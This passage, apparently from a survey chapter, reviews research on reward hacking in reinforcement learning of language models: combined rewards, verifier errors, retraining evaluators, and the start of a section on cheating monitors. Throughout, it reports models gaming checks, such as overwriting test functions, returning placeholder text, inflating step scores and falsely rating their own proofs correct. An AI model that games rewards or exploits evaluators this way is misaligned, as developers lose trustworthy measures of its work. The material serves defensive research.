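False alarms also do more harm under strict rules. If the process check gives a legitimate success 0.4 instead of 0.9, the sum falls by half a point and the solution still ranks well, but the gate gives it zero, the same as a failure.

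### Weighted sums in practice

OpenAI used a weighted sum to teach chat models when and how to refuse requests. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, added graded rules to a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …

Most of the φ terms are a language model's estimate of the probability that a simple statement about the answer is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". To choose the weights w, the researchers generated four answers of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts and minimised a hinge loss over pairs of answers:

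loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

The loss is zero only if the better answer's total reward is at least one point higher than the worse answer's. The fitted rules therefore have to outweigh the reward model wherever that model prefers the worse answer.

In a human evaluation, the resulting policy avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and avoided refusing harmless requests 97.0% of the time. A policy trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 97.1 for the first policy, 91.7 for the second, and 95.8 for a policy trained only for helpfulness. The researchers also tried routing, which used only the rules on safety prompts and only the reward model on other prompts. The routed policy refused slightly more harmless requests than the original policy, so the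 reward model helped even on prompts the rules covered.

Fitted weights produce the right ranking only for answers like those in the fitting data, and a policy in training may move away from them. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, set their weights by hand for multiple-choice medical questions:

reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × format penalty

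The early-answer penalty applies when the model's reasoning resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the format penalty when too much text comes before the reasoning. The table shows the share of answers with either fault:

| Model | Test questions | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same dataset as training | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Different dataset | 45% | 20% |
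| Llama-3.2-3B | Same dataset as training | 11% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Different dataset | 32% | 36% |

For Llama, the penalties did not carry over to the different dataset, where its accuracy also fell from 20% to 15%. The experiment used only 1,000 training questions and 200 test questions per dataset. Its measure of hacking used the same two detectors as the penalties, so it would not detect a policy that had learned to give away the answer using different wording.

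### Making one signal depend on another

When developers can check the final answer, they can count the process score only if that answer is correct. *HaPRL* (2026) does this for an agent that searches for visual evidence, using outcome × process as the reward. A wrong answer gets zero reward, and the process judge runs only on correct answers, where it scores a well-founded search above a lucky guess. The policy can therefore still learn from a group of answers that are all correct, but not from a group that are all wrong.

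*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets some training signal from wrong answers in mathematics by subtracting the average from their process scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for three wrong answers become bonuses of +0.3, 0 and −0.3. Training can then favour the better attempts without raising the average reward for fluent but wrong reasoning. Developers can also mix rules, as in the DeepSeekMath-V2 reward, which uses both a product and a sum.

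Researchers have tested conditional rewards most directly on instructions with constraints that a program can check. A user might ask for a blog title in double angle brackets, and a model can pass the check by returning the literal text "<<title>>". *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) added a language-model judge to decide whether the answer does what the user wanted. An answer earns 1 if it passes both the judge and the original checks, and 0 otherwise.

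Separate trap instructions measured the hacking rate. They were kept out of training, so the policy had no incentive to avoid these traps. The intent check lowered the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The traps detect only four known tricks, such as copying placeholders or repeating a letter to reach a word count, so they could miss new ones.

Others have added a preference model's score to the verifier's reward, which Guo and colleagues say trades instruction following against general ability. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) looked for a second signal that needs no extra model. They found that reward hacking affects even leading models. When they asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to explain something using exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4".

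Their method, CALIF, uses the frozen reference copy of the policy to measure how likely an answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. An answer that ignores the request should be unlikely. Before training, the reference copy answers each prompt with and without the constraint, and the likelihoods of these two answers set a lower and an upper bound. The reward is then:

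- below the lower bound: the verifier's reward
- between the bounds: the verifier's reward, plus 0.1 if it is above zero
- above the upper bound: zero

The upper bound exists because likelihood is easy to exploit. When rewarded directly for likelihood, Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat itself. Its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 on a ten-point scale. Removing either bound from CALIF also lowered quality below its starting level.

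The table gives averages over five small models, with GPT-5.6 Sol judging quality:

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Verifier only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF lost more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction, but at least part of that gain had come from answers that neglected the request. A stronger KL penalty worked less well than CALIF. On Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty large enough to restore quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.0%, compared with 28.8% for CALIF and 22.2% for the untrained model.

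Yoon and colleagues also tested a bonus for answers that scored above a judge's average. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Tülu 3 8B scored 5.43 for quality and satisfied 26.9% of constraints, compared with 5.23 and 29.8% for CALIF. The policy trained with the judge has an advantage on quality because its reward used the same instructions as the evaluation.

### Filtering answers instead of scoring them

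A filter uses the process score to choose which answers the policy trains on, and leaves the reward itself to the outcome. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested this on mathematics with a method called PROF. The policy writes more answers than it needs, and a process reward model scores their steps. For a correct answer, the program then calculates:

consistency = average step score − a penalty for having only one step or too many

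PROF keeps the correct answers with the highest consistency. One version, PROF-POS, picks wrong answers at random, while the other, PROF-BOTH, keeps those with the worst steps. Both versions balance the numbers of correct and wrong answers as far as possible.

The researchers compared PROF with ordinary GRPO and with a weighted sum of outcome and average step score. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

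| Model | Outcome only | Weighted sum | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The weighted sum did worse than using no process score, because the policy learned to write long, repetitive steps that raised the average. PROF did better in five of six cases. It also worked with a weaker process reward model, and the 7B model still scored 51.0% with PROF-POS. Filtering at random helped only slightly, so most of the benefit came from the process scores. PROF needs more computation than GRPO, but it still did better when the researchers compared the two using equal computation.

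The process scores were only a rough guide to flawed reasoning. Before training, Claude found flaws in 26% of the 7B model's correct answers. Dropping the half with the lowest process scores removed 66% of these flawed answers, compared with about 50% expected from dropping half at random. PROF's effect on the trained policy's reasoning depends on the measure. On problems that both PROF and ordinary GRPO solved, the researchers sampled eight continuations from each step. PROF's steps led to the right answer more often, by 9.2% to 37.4% depending on the benchmark. This lead is much larger than PROF's lead in final accuracy, but it doesn't show that the steps were valid. When Claude looked for flaws directly, it found them in 6% of PROF's correct answers and 8% of those from ordinary GRPO.

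A filter still creates some pressure to score well on the process reward model, since high-scoring answers are more likely to be kept and reinforced. The pressure is weaker than with a sum because a higher process score adds no reward once the filter has kept an answer. PROF-POS ignores process scores for wrong answers. A later section compares dropping suspected cheating with penalising it.

### Rewarding the outcome and penalising the path

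Some rules of conduct don't affect whether a task succeeds. An agent that makes phone calls for a customer might settle a bill by calling outside business hours, and an outcome reward would still give it full reward. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) adds a second signal for such cases. A simple program checks every action, subtracting reward from the specific action that breaks a rule and adding reward to one that meets a requirement, such as reading a file before changing it. The training code normalises these action rewards separately from the outcome reward so that neither dominates the other.

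Li and Shi explain when a second signal can help by looking at how much rewards vary within a group. For reward = outcome + β × path score:

variance of reward = variance of outcome + β² × variance of path score + 2β × covariance of outcome and path score

If the answers in a group all succeed or all fail, the first and last terms are zero. GRPO can then learn only if the path scores differ. Penalties often create this difference because some attempts break a rule and others don't. Rewards for partial progress create one only if some attempts get further than others. In 156 attempts at software repairs where partial progress was possible, a 30-billion-parameter model never made any required test pass, so a reward for the fraction of tests passed would not have helped it learn.

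Progress rewards helped in theorem proving, where a program can count the remaining goals. With them, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 with outcome rewards alone.

Li and Shi tested penalties on TerminalBench, where an agent runs real commands in a container. They trained Qwen3-4B five times with each reward:

| Measure | Outcome only | Outcome and path penalty |
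|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful actions per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs. The agent did not avoid harm by doing less, but it solved so few tasks that the experiment can't show how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's performance. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained on outcomes alone broke rules in nearly every episode, while agents trained with the full method broke almost none and still solved the tasks.

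The method depends on four design choices:

- **Penalise specific actions, not a lack of progress.** An agent can avoid all unproductive steps by taking no steps.
- **Keep the outcome reward.** When Li and Shi trained a theorem prover only on a penalty for errors, its success fell to about zero in all three runs because it learned not to try. They call this the inaction trap.
- **Reward compliance as well as penalising violations.** Without this credit, agents learned more slowly and less reliably.
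- **Make good behaviour reachable and the rule hard to exploit.** In one task the agent had to request access before writing to a file, but never tried doing so. Every reward failed until the researchers added a demonstration.

These choices suit violations that leave the outcome unchanged, but overwriting the tests earns the outcome reward. If the signals are summed into one reward, the penalty must be larger than the reward for passing, or the hack still scores higher than an honest attempt that fails.

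Many rules are too vague for a simple program to check, so Li and Shi also had the policy's own model act as the critic. On airline customer service, the critic identified failed episodes much better than hand-written rules did, with an F1 of 0.63 against 0.23. But it did not help as a training reward, with the average task reward going from 0.01 to 0.00, while training on outcomes alone raised it from 0.09 to 0.50.

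In another test, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the critic found every violation that the rule program found, and only 6% of its flags were false. Yet the policy trained with the critic committed 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for the policy trained with the rule program. Training with a frozen copy of the critic gave equally bad results, so changes to the critic during training weren't the cause. Li and Shi attribute the difference to the false flags.

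They conclude that a learned critic "relocates the hack", because the policy can exploit the critic instead of the task. These two tests show that the critic failed to teach the policy, but not that the policy learned to fool it. The rule program's results also varied widely between runs. Its success rate averaged 33% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would produce. The critics were small models judging their own work, so the finding may not extend to a stronger, separate judge like the one that held up in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

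### When correct answers and hacks earn the same reward

A combined reward fails completely on any hack that scores the same as a correct answer, as in the false-pass example. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out what training does in this situation. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, then

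share of correct answers = p × (1 − q)

The reward depends only on p. If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 60%, the reward improves but the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 32%.

Whether q grows depends on how the policy's parameters link different kinds of answer. Let g, h and n be the average directions of parameter change that make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers more likely. Then q grows when

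(h − g) · (g − n) + q × ‖h − g‖² > 0

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it increases with q, so hacks can reinforce their own growth. In a simple simulation, correctness and reward both improved when q started at 10%. When q started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when it started at 50%, correctness fell throughout.

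The verifier's feedback alone can't reveal which of these is happening. Suppose that it accepts answers A and B. In one possible world A is correct and B is a hack, and in another it is the reverse. The verifier rewards both answers in both worlds, so the complete training record is the same. Moya and colleagues used this argument to prove three limits on any method that relies only on that record:

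- It can't detect hacks any more often than it raises false alarms when there are none.
- It can't guarantee to identify which accepted answers are hacks, even if it knows that some are.
- It can't guarantee to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers.

The last limit applies to penalties for drifting from the reference policy, and collecting more rewards from the same verifier doesn't overcome it. But the proofs don't rule out improvement from a judge that recognises an overwritten test, because that judge has information about correctness that the verifier lacks. An added signal therefore helps only if it scores some hacks differently from correct answers.

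Audits are one source of such information, since they show whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audit results to calculate a parameter change that makes the audited hacks less likely, then remove the part of this change that would affect how fast total acceptance grows. Because every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

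The experiment trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two. The model first trained on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers, then went through 20 rounds of GRPO. Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers by the end, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a random quarter, 95.2% were.

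Partial audits probably worked so well because every hack in this task had the same form, so correcting some made the others less likely. The formal guarantee requires audits to cover every hack the policy produces. It also assumes that audit labels are right and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, conditions that rarely hold in open-ended work.

### Hacks that work on many prompts

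If a hack and a correct answer earn the same reward on a prompt, the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was before training in the exact solution for training with a KL penalty. Real training departs from this solution because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update for one prompt changes the answers to others.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured this effect with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. With only 100 possible answers, they could calculate every probability exactly. Their verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, while keeping the total number of verifier errors constant.

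Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training lowered this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. If the verifier accepts 17 on only one problem, the policy gets no reward for writing 17 on the other 63, which makes 17 less likely on all of them. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, that answer was rewarded on every problem, and the wrong share rose to 16% on average, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The difference was much larger with GRPO, where the share fell by 10 points with separate wrong answers and rose by 66 points with a shared one.

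Giving every problem its own copy of the model removed the dependence on how many problems shared the error. A strong KL penalty also removed the beneficial effect. With separate wrong answers, the penalty returned the share of hacks to its starting level and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The same number of verifier repairs can therefore have very different effects on accuracy. Li and colleagues planted shared and separate errors in one verifier, then fixed either the shared error or an equal number of separate ones. Accuracy reached 98.7% after fixing the shared error and 90.9% after fixing the separate ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer watching the reward would not have noticed the difference.

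The model had about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers planted the errors themselves. In larger models, hacks may carry over between prompts in less obvious ways, such as through a common style of evasion. But the distinction does apply to familiar coding hacks, since a program that overwrites run_tests() passes on every problem and a memorised list of answers passes on only one. If the effect holds in large models, developers with limited time for audits should first look for exploits that work across many tasks.

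## Retraining the evaluator as the model improves

A learned evaluator is trained on a sample of answers, usually ones the policy wrote before its own training began. As the policy changes, it writes answers unlike that sample, and the evaluator has to extrapolate. Suppose one reply in 1,000 opens with a certain word. A set of 10,000 pairwise comparisons then contains about 20 such replies, too few for a reward model to learn whether raters like the opening. If the reward model happens to overrate the opening slightly, training can make it common in the policy's replies.

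*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of drift in a counselling model trained against a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A creative-writing model trained against a different reward model put the word "galactic" in almost all its stories, whatever the prompt.

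Developers can keep the evaluator up to date by collecting judgements on the policy's current answers and retraining on them. But new human labels are expensive, and the remaining mistakes get harder for people to spot as the policy improves, so developers want AI models to produce some of the labels.

### A verifier for proofs, and a check on the verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combines all three remedies in one system that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A learned verifier supplies the reward by assessing the whole argument, not just the conclusion, and another AI evaluator checks the verifier's objections.

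The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds, and gives one of three scores under a rubric:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

To train it, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning:

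verifier's reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|)

The format term is 1 if the evaluation follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward was itself misspecified. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the experts score it 0. A verifier that misses this error but reports a nonexistent one, and so also scores the proof 0, earns the full reward. The reward therefore doesn't train the verifier to find the real error, and anyone who uses its comments to repair the proof will change the wrong line.

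Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians score the verifier's analyses, checking whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. They trained a meta-verifier on these judgements and added its score to the reward:

verifier's reward = format × score accuracy × meta-verification score

The analysis containing the invented error should now earn a meta-verification score of 0, which makes its whole reward 0. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The quality figure comes from the meta-verifier, whose score was also the training reward, so it could rise because the analyses became more truthful or only because they became better at getting high scores from the meta-verifier.

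### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The policy in this system is a proof generator. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They made the self-assessment part of its reward:

generator's reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

self-assessment score = (1 − |generator's own score − verifier's score|) × meta-verification score

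The table shows the highest reward possible in several cases:

| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, but fools the verifier | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, but fools the verifier | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

When the verifier catches a wrong proof, the generator gets a higher reward if its assessment reports the error. This also lets the generator learn from problems it can't yet solve. If all 16 proofs in a group are wrong but four come with an honest assessment, GRPO reinforces those four, whereas the proof score alone would provide no training signal.

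The incentive reverses when the verifier accepts a wrong proof. The generator then receives 1.00 for calling the proof correct and at most 0.76 for calling it wrong, because the reward measures agreement with the verifier. If one such proof, labelled correct, appears among 15 failed proofs that the generator labels wrong, training favours the false label over the accurate ones.

The generator may also be well placed to find such proofs, because it starts each round of training as a copy of the newly trained verifier, and Goel and colleagues found that judges tend to accept mistakes like their own. The system can keep working only if the verifier keeps learning to catch the mistakes that the generator has learned to get past it.

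### Labels without people

The most useful proofs for retraining the verifier are those whose flaws it often misses, which are also slow for people to label. Shao and colleagues automated this work in steps:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a flaw, several times over. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
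3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis has a confirmed flaw, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose a single analysis has a 30% chance of catching a fatal flaw in a proof, the meta-verifier confirms every real flaw, and a label of 0 requires two valid analyses. With eight analyses, the procedure correctly labels the proof 0 74% of the time, discards it or refers it to an expert 20% of the time, and wrongly labels it as correct 6% of the time. A single analysis would miss the flaw 70% of the time.

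Running the verifier repeatedly doesn't help with a flaw it never catches. If it always accepts a certain false lemma, all eight analyses will accept it, and the proof will get a label of 1. The meta-verifier can catch false alarms, but it won't catch this error because it checks only the flaws that an analysis reports. Retraining on these labels would then reinforce the verifier's mistake.

The automatic procedure replaced all human labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

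In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined in more detail how often automatic labels can be trusted. They obtained five judgements of each proof from three language models and kept only proofs on which all five agreed. They then grouped the proofs by problem source, prompting method and the model that wrote the proof, and had people audit a small sample from each group. Twelve of the 30 groups failed the audit, despite the unanimous judgements. In the 18 that passed, people agreed with the labels 94.3% of the time on average.

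The audits took less than 100 hours, while the researchers estimated that labelling the whole dataset by hand would have taken at least 1,200. Training on the resulting dataset raised their largest verifier's accuracy on human-labelled proofs from 72.5% to 82.4%. The method suits a dataset that developers build once. If they retrain the verifier for each new policy, each policy may write a new kind of proof, so a group that passed its audit in one round could fail in the next.

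Yang and colleagues also found that training a verifier can go wrong in much the same way as training any other policy. They rewarded the verifier only for correct verdicts, which random guessing produces half the time, so the reward sometimes reinforced rambling or garbled evaluations. In the failed runs they examined, training often broke down within 5 to 10 steps after such text became noticeable. They added another model to check the evaluations for fluency and gave no reward to those that failed.

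### Who graded the results

For its hardest tests, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs of each problem, analysed each proof 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proof, and judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. Experts also graded its proofs on a separate benchmark of 60 olympiad-style problems.

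Other results depend on the system's own verifier. The verifier graded a comparison on 91 school competition problems, where DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also graded an experiment where the generator repeatedly revised its proofs of IMO shortlist problems. Higher scores after revision could mean that the proofs improved, or that they became better suited to the verifier used to train the generator.

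The paper has no direct test for reward hacking. Such a test might compare experts' grades with the verifier's at several points in training, or repeat the training with a frozen verifier. The closest evidence is that the proofs of every fully solved competition problem passed all 64 checks, and that the generator usually identified the real flaws in the other proofs. If the generator had learned many ways to fool the verifier, experts would probably have found more errors in the proofs it presented as complete. But the three competitions have only 24 problems in total, and the long search removed many bad proofs before an expert saw any.

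Stronger models and computer-checked proofs have since overtaken these results. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the model writes its proof in a formal language and a program checks every step, so training doesn't need a learned verifier that a policy could exploit. DeepSeekMath-V2's design remains relevant to subjects without such a checker, though developers will also find it harder to get reliable expert scores to start from in those subjects.

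### Updating a judge on tasks with known answers

Developers can retrain a judge for open-ended work without new human labels by using tasks that a program can check. The technical report for *Kimi K2* (2025), a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a version of this in which the model judges its own answers. For an open-ended request, the model writes several answers and then compares them in pairs, using rubrics that include general values, criteria that people wrote for particular tasks, and rules intended to prevent reward hacking.

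In *Kimi K2*, the critic first learns from existing preference data. During reinforcement learning, developers keep updating it with the policy's latest answers to tasks whose results a program can verify. They expect that learning to recognise correct code or mathematics will also improve the critic's judgement of other work. The updates keep its training current with the policy, but the wider improvement depends on the skill carrying over. Checking an equation teaches little about whether a story is moving, and training on mathematics might never penalise a bias towards a confident tone. The benchmark results reflect the entire training process, so they don't show how much the critic's updates contributed.

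Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, tested a related idea within mathematics. Their method, RISE, trains one model to solve problems and to score its own solutions. In each step, the model writes solutions, a program compares the answers with the known ones, and the model then learns to predict the program's scores. The table compares it with training on problem-solving alone, averaged over five benchmarks:

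| Model | Problems solved, ordinary training | Problems solved, RISE | Own answers scored correctly, ordinary training | Own answers scored correctly, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

The large gains in self-assessment are less convincing for the smallest model because about three-quarters of its answers are wrong. It could classify up to 75.6% of them correctly by rejecting everything, slightly more than it achieved. For the 7B model, rejecting everything would give at most 57.1%, so its 69.2% is better evidence that it learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. When an answer was chosen by a vote among four of the 7B model's solutions, weighting the votes by the model's own scores raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

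Liu and colleagues also trained a version of the model to score solutions written by a separately trained model instead of its own current solutions. This version solved problems about as well but was considerably less accurate at scoring its own answers. An evaluator apparently learns more from the current policy's mistakes than from a fixed collection of another model's mistakes.

Known answers matter in retraining the evaluator. When Li and Shi used a small model as its own critic during training, the policy did not learn to follow rules from it.

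Developers can also improve an evaluator without retraining it. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate apps and websites by prompting existing models to play four roles. A selector picks the steps that matter, such as opening the camera and taking the photo. A verifier compares the screen before and after each of these steps, a reviewer looks for gaps in the evidence, and a judge decides whether the agent completed the task. The system is designed to reduce false passes, even though the judge will reject some real successes as a result. This fits Arunkumar and colleagues' finding that optimistic verifiers do more damage. Using the system as the reward improved results on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, by 10.3%. The evaluator does not adapt to changes in the policy's behavior, but developers could replace the underlying models with newer ones.

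### Frozen and retrained critics

The most direct comparison of a frozen critic with a retrained one comes from Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*. In their method, ECHO, an agent attempts a task, a critic explains what went wrong, and the agent tries again with this advice. The critic's reward depends on how much the score improves:

critic's reward = log((1.1 − score before) / (1.1 − score after))

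An improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 earns a reward of about 0.11, while one from 0.9 to 1.0 earns 0.69. This encourages the critic to look for the small flaws that remain when the agent is already good.

The researchers first checked whether the agent's mistakes changed during training by having Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose the failures of early, middle and late versions on the same test tasks. In online shopping and web research, the most common causes of failure shifted substantially. In household tasks and simulated science experiments, some errors persisted, but the overall mix still changed.

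They then repeated the training with the critic frozen. The table shows the agents' scores when trained without a critic, with a frozen critic and with an updated one:

| Task | 4B: none | 4B: frozen | 4B: updated | 7B: none | 7B: frozen | 7B: updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Household | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Science | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
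| Web research | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.8 |

The updated critic did best in all eight cases. In three of them, the agent did worse with the frozen critic than with none, and the losses were largest in the science tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent followed advice that no longer fitted its problems.

Part of the difference may come from training the critic at all, since the frozen one seems to have been an ordinary model that had never learned to give useful advice. The shopping results are better evidence that critics become outdated, because the frozen critic did well at first and fell behind later. The experiment shows that outdated advice can hold back learning, but it doesn't test whether retraining prevents reward hacking, because the critic only gives advice and a fixed external reward scores the agent.

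### Repeated rounds of retraining

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied reward hacking directly, using a design like Gao and colleagues'. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the gold model chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it.

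In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the policy moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances, and the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. By the fourth round there was four times as much data as in the first, which could explain some of the gain. But a reward model trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than the first one, with no more data, so newer comparisons help even without a larger dataset. Averaging the scores of the reward models from every round was no better than using the latest one, except when the reward models were larger.

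Results also depended on which policy each round started from, and returning to the original policy every time was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the damage from earlier hacking. In one set of runs, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its answers had become less varied, which left it with few better alternatives to learn from. Repairing the evaluator therefore doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already exploited it, and a developer who discovers a hack late may have to return to an earlier version of the policy. DeepSeekMath-V2 carries its models forward from one round to the next, which saves computation but risks keeping the damage from earlier hacking.

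The policy had only 410 million parameters, and the reward models had at most 160 million. The gold model also gave consistent labels of the same quality in every round. Human raters may get worse at judging as a policy improves, so later rounds could help less in practice.

### Repairing known faults

Baldo and colleagues tested whether a list of known hacks is enough to repair a reward model. They had found 20 suspicious habits in the counselling model's answers, such as asking several questions at once. They made about 15,000 new comparisons in which an answer with none of these habits beat an answer with at least one, added the new comparisons to the original 30,000, and trained a new reward model.

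The policy also hacked the new reward model, mostly in new ways. Its score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Accuracy on ordinary test comparisons gave no useful information about the hacking. It was 78.5% for the old reward model and 78.6% for the new one.

This experiment is weaker evidence against retraining than it first appears, because the researchers tried only one round and selected the preferred answers from those that the old reward model had scored highly. The new model therefore learned to avoid the listed habits but may have inherited many of the old one's other preferences. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, new labels from the gold model could correct any error that appeared in the policy's answers.

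Baldo and colleagues' own method, Dynalize, updates the reward while training continues. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and a smaller judge checks every answer against the list:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

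A penalty leaves the list when the policy stops triggering it. The table shows benchmark scores over 200 training steps:

| Task | Training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also graded the counselling benchmark, so it might have favoured answers that suited its own penalties. But the difference in final scores was similar with another judge, Kimi K3, which gave Dynalize 4.06 and the reward model alone 3.54. Dynalize also helped when the researchers used the retrained reward model.

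With Dynalize, scores still fell slightly after their peak. The method can only penalise habits that appear in several answers and that the language model identifies as bad. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on a form of hacking that the evaluator can't detect, in which case the penalty list would stop growing even though the problem remained.

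Constant updates also make it hard to know whether fixing one fault has reintroduced another. For agents that use software tools, *Reward Engine* (2026) instead tests the evaluator against counterexamples before use, accepts a repair only if the evaluator still handles the earlier cases correctly, and then freezes the evaluator while it is in use. This protects old repairs, much as Wolf and colleagues did by keeping the comparisons from every round. If the evaluator were frozen during reinforcement learning, however, a policy that found a new exploit would keep earning reward for it until the next repair.

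## AI monitors that penalise or discard cheating during training

Developers often can't repair a reward before a policy finds the fault in it. They can keep the faulty reward and add a monitor that looks for signs of cheating rather than scoring the quality of the work. Some monitors are judges that read the answer. Others are probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations as it processes the answer.

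### From a flag to an update

The monitor scores each answer in a group for suspected cheating, and the training program flags every answer that scores above a threshold. The program can then either subtract a penalty from the flagged answer's reward or exclude the answer from both the group's average and the update.

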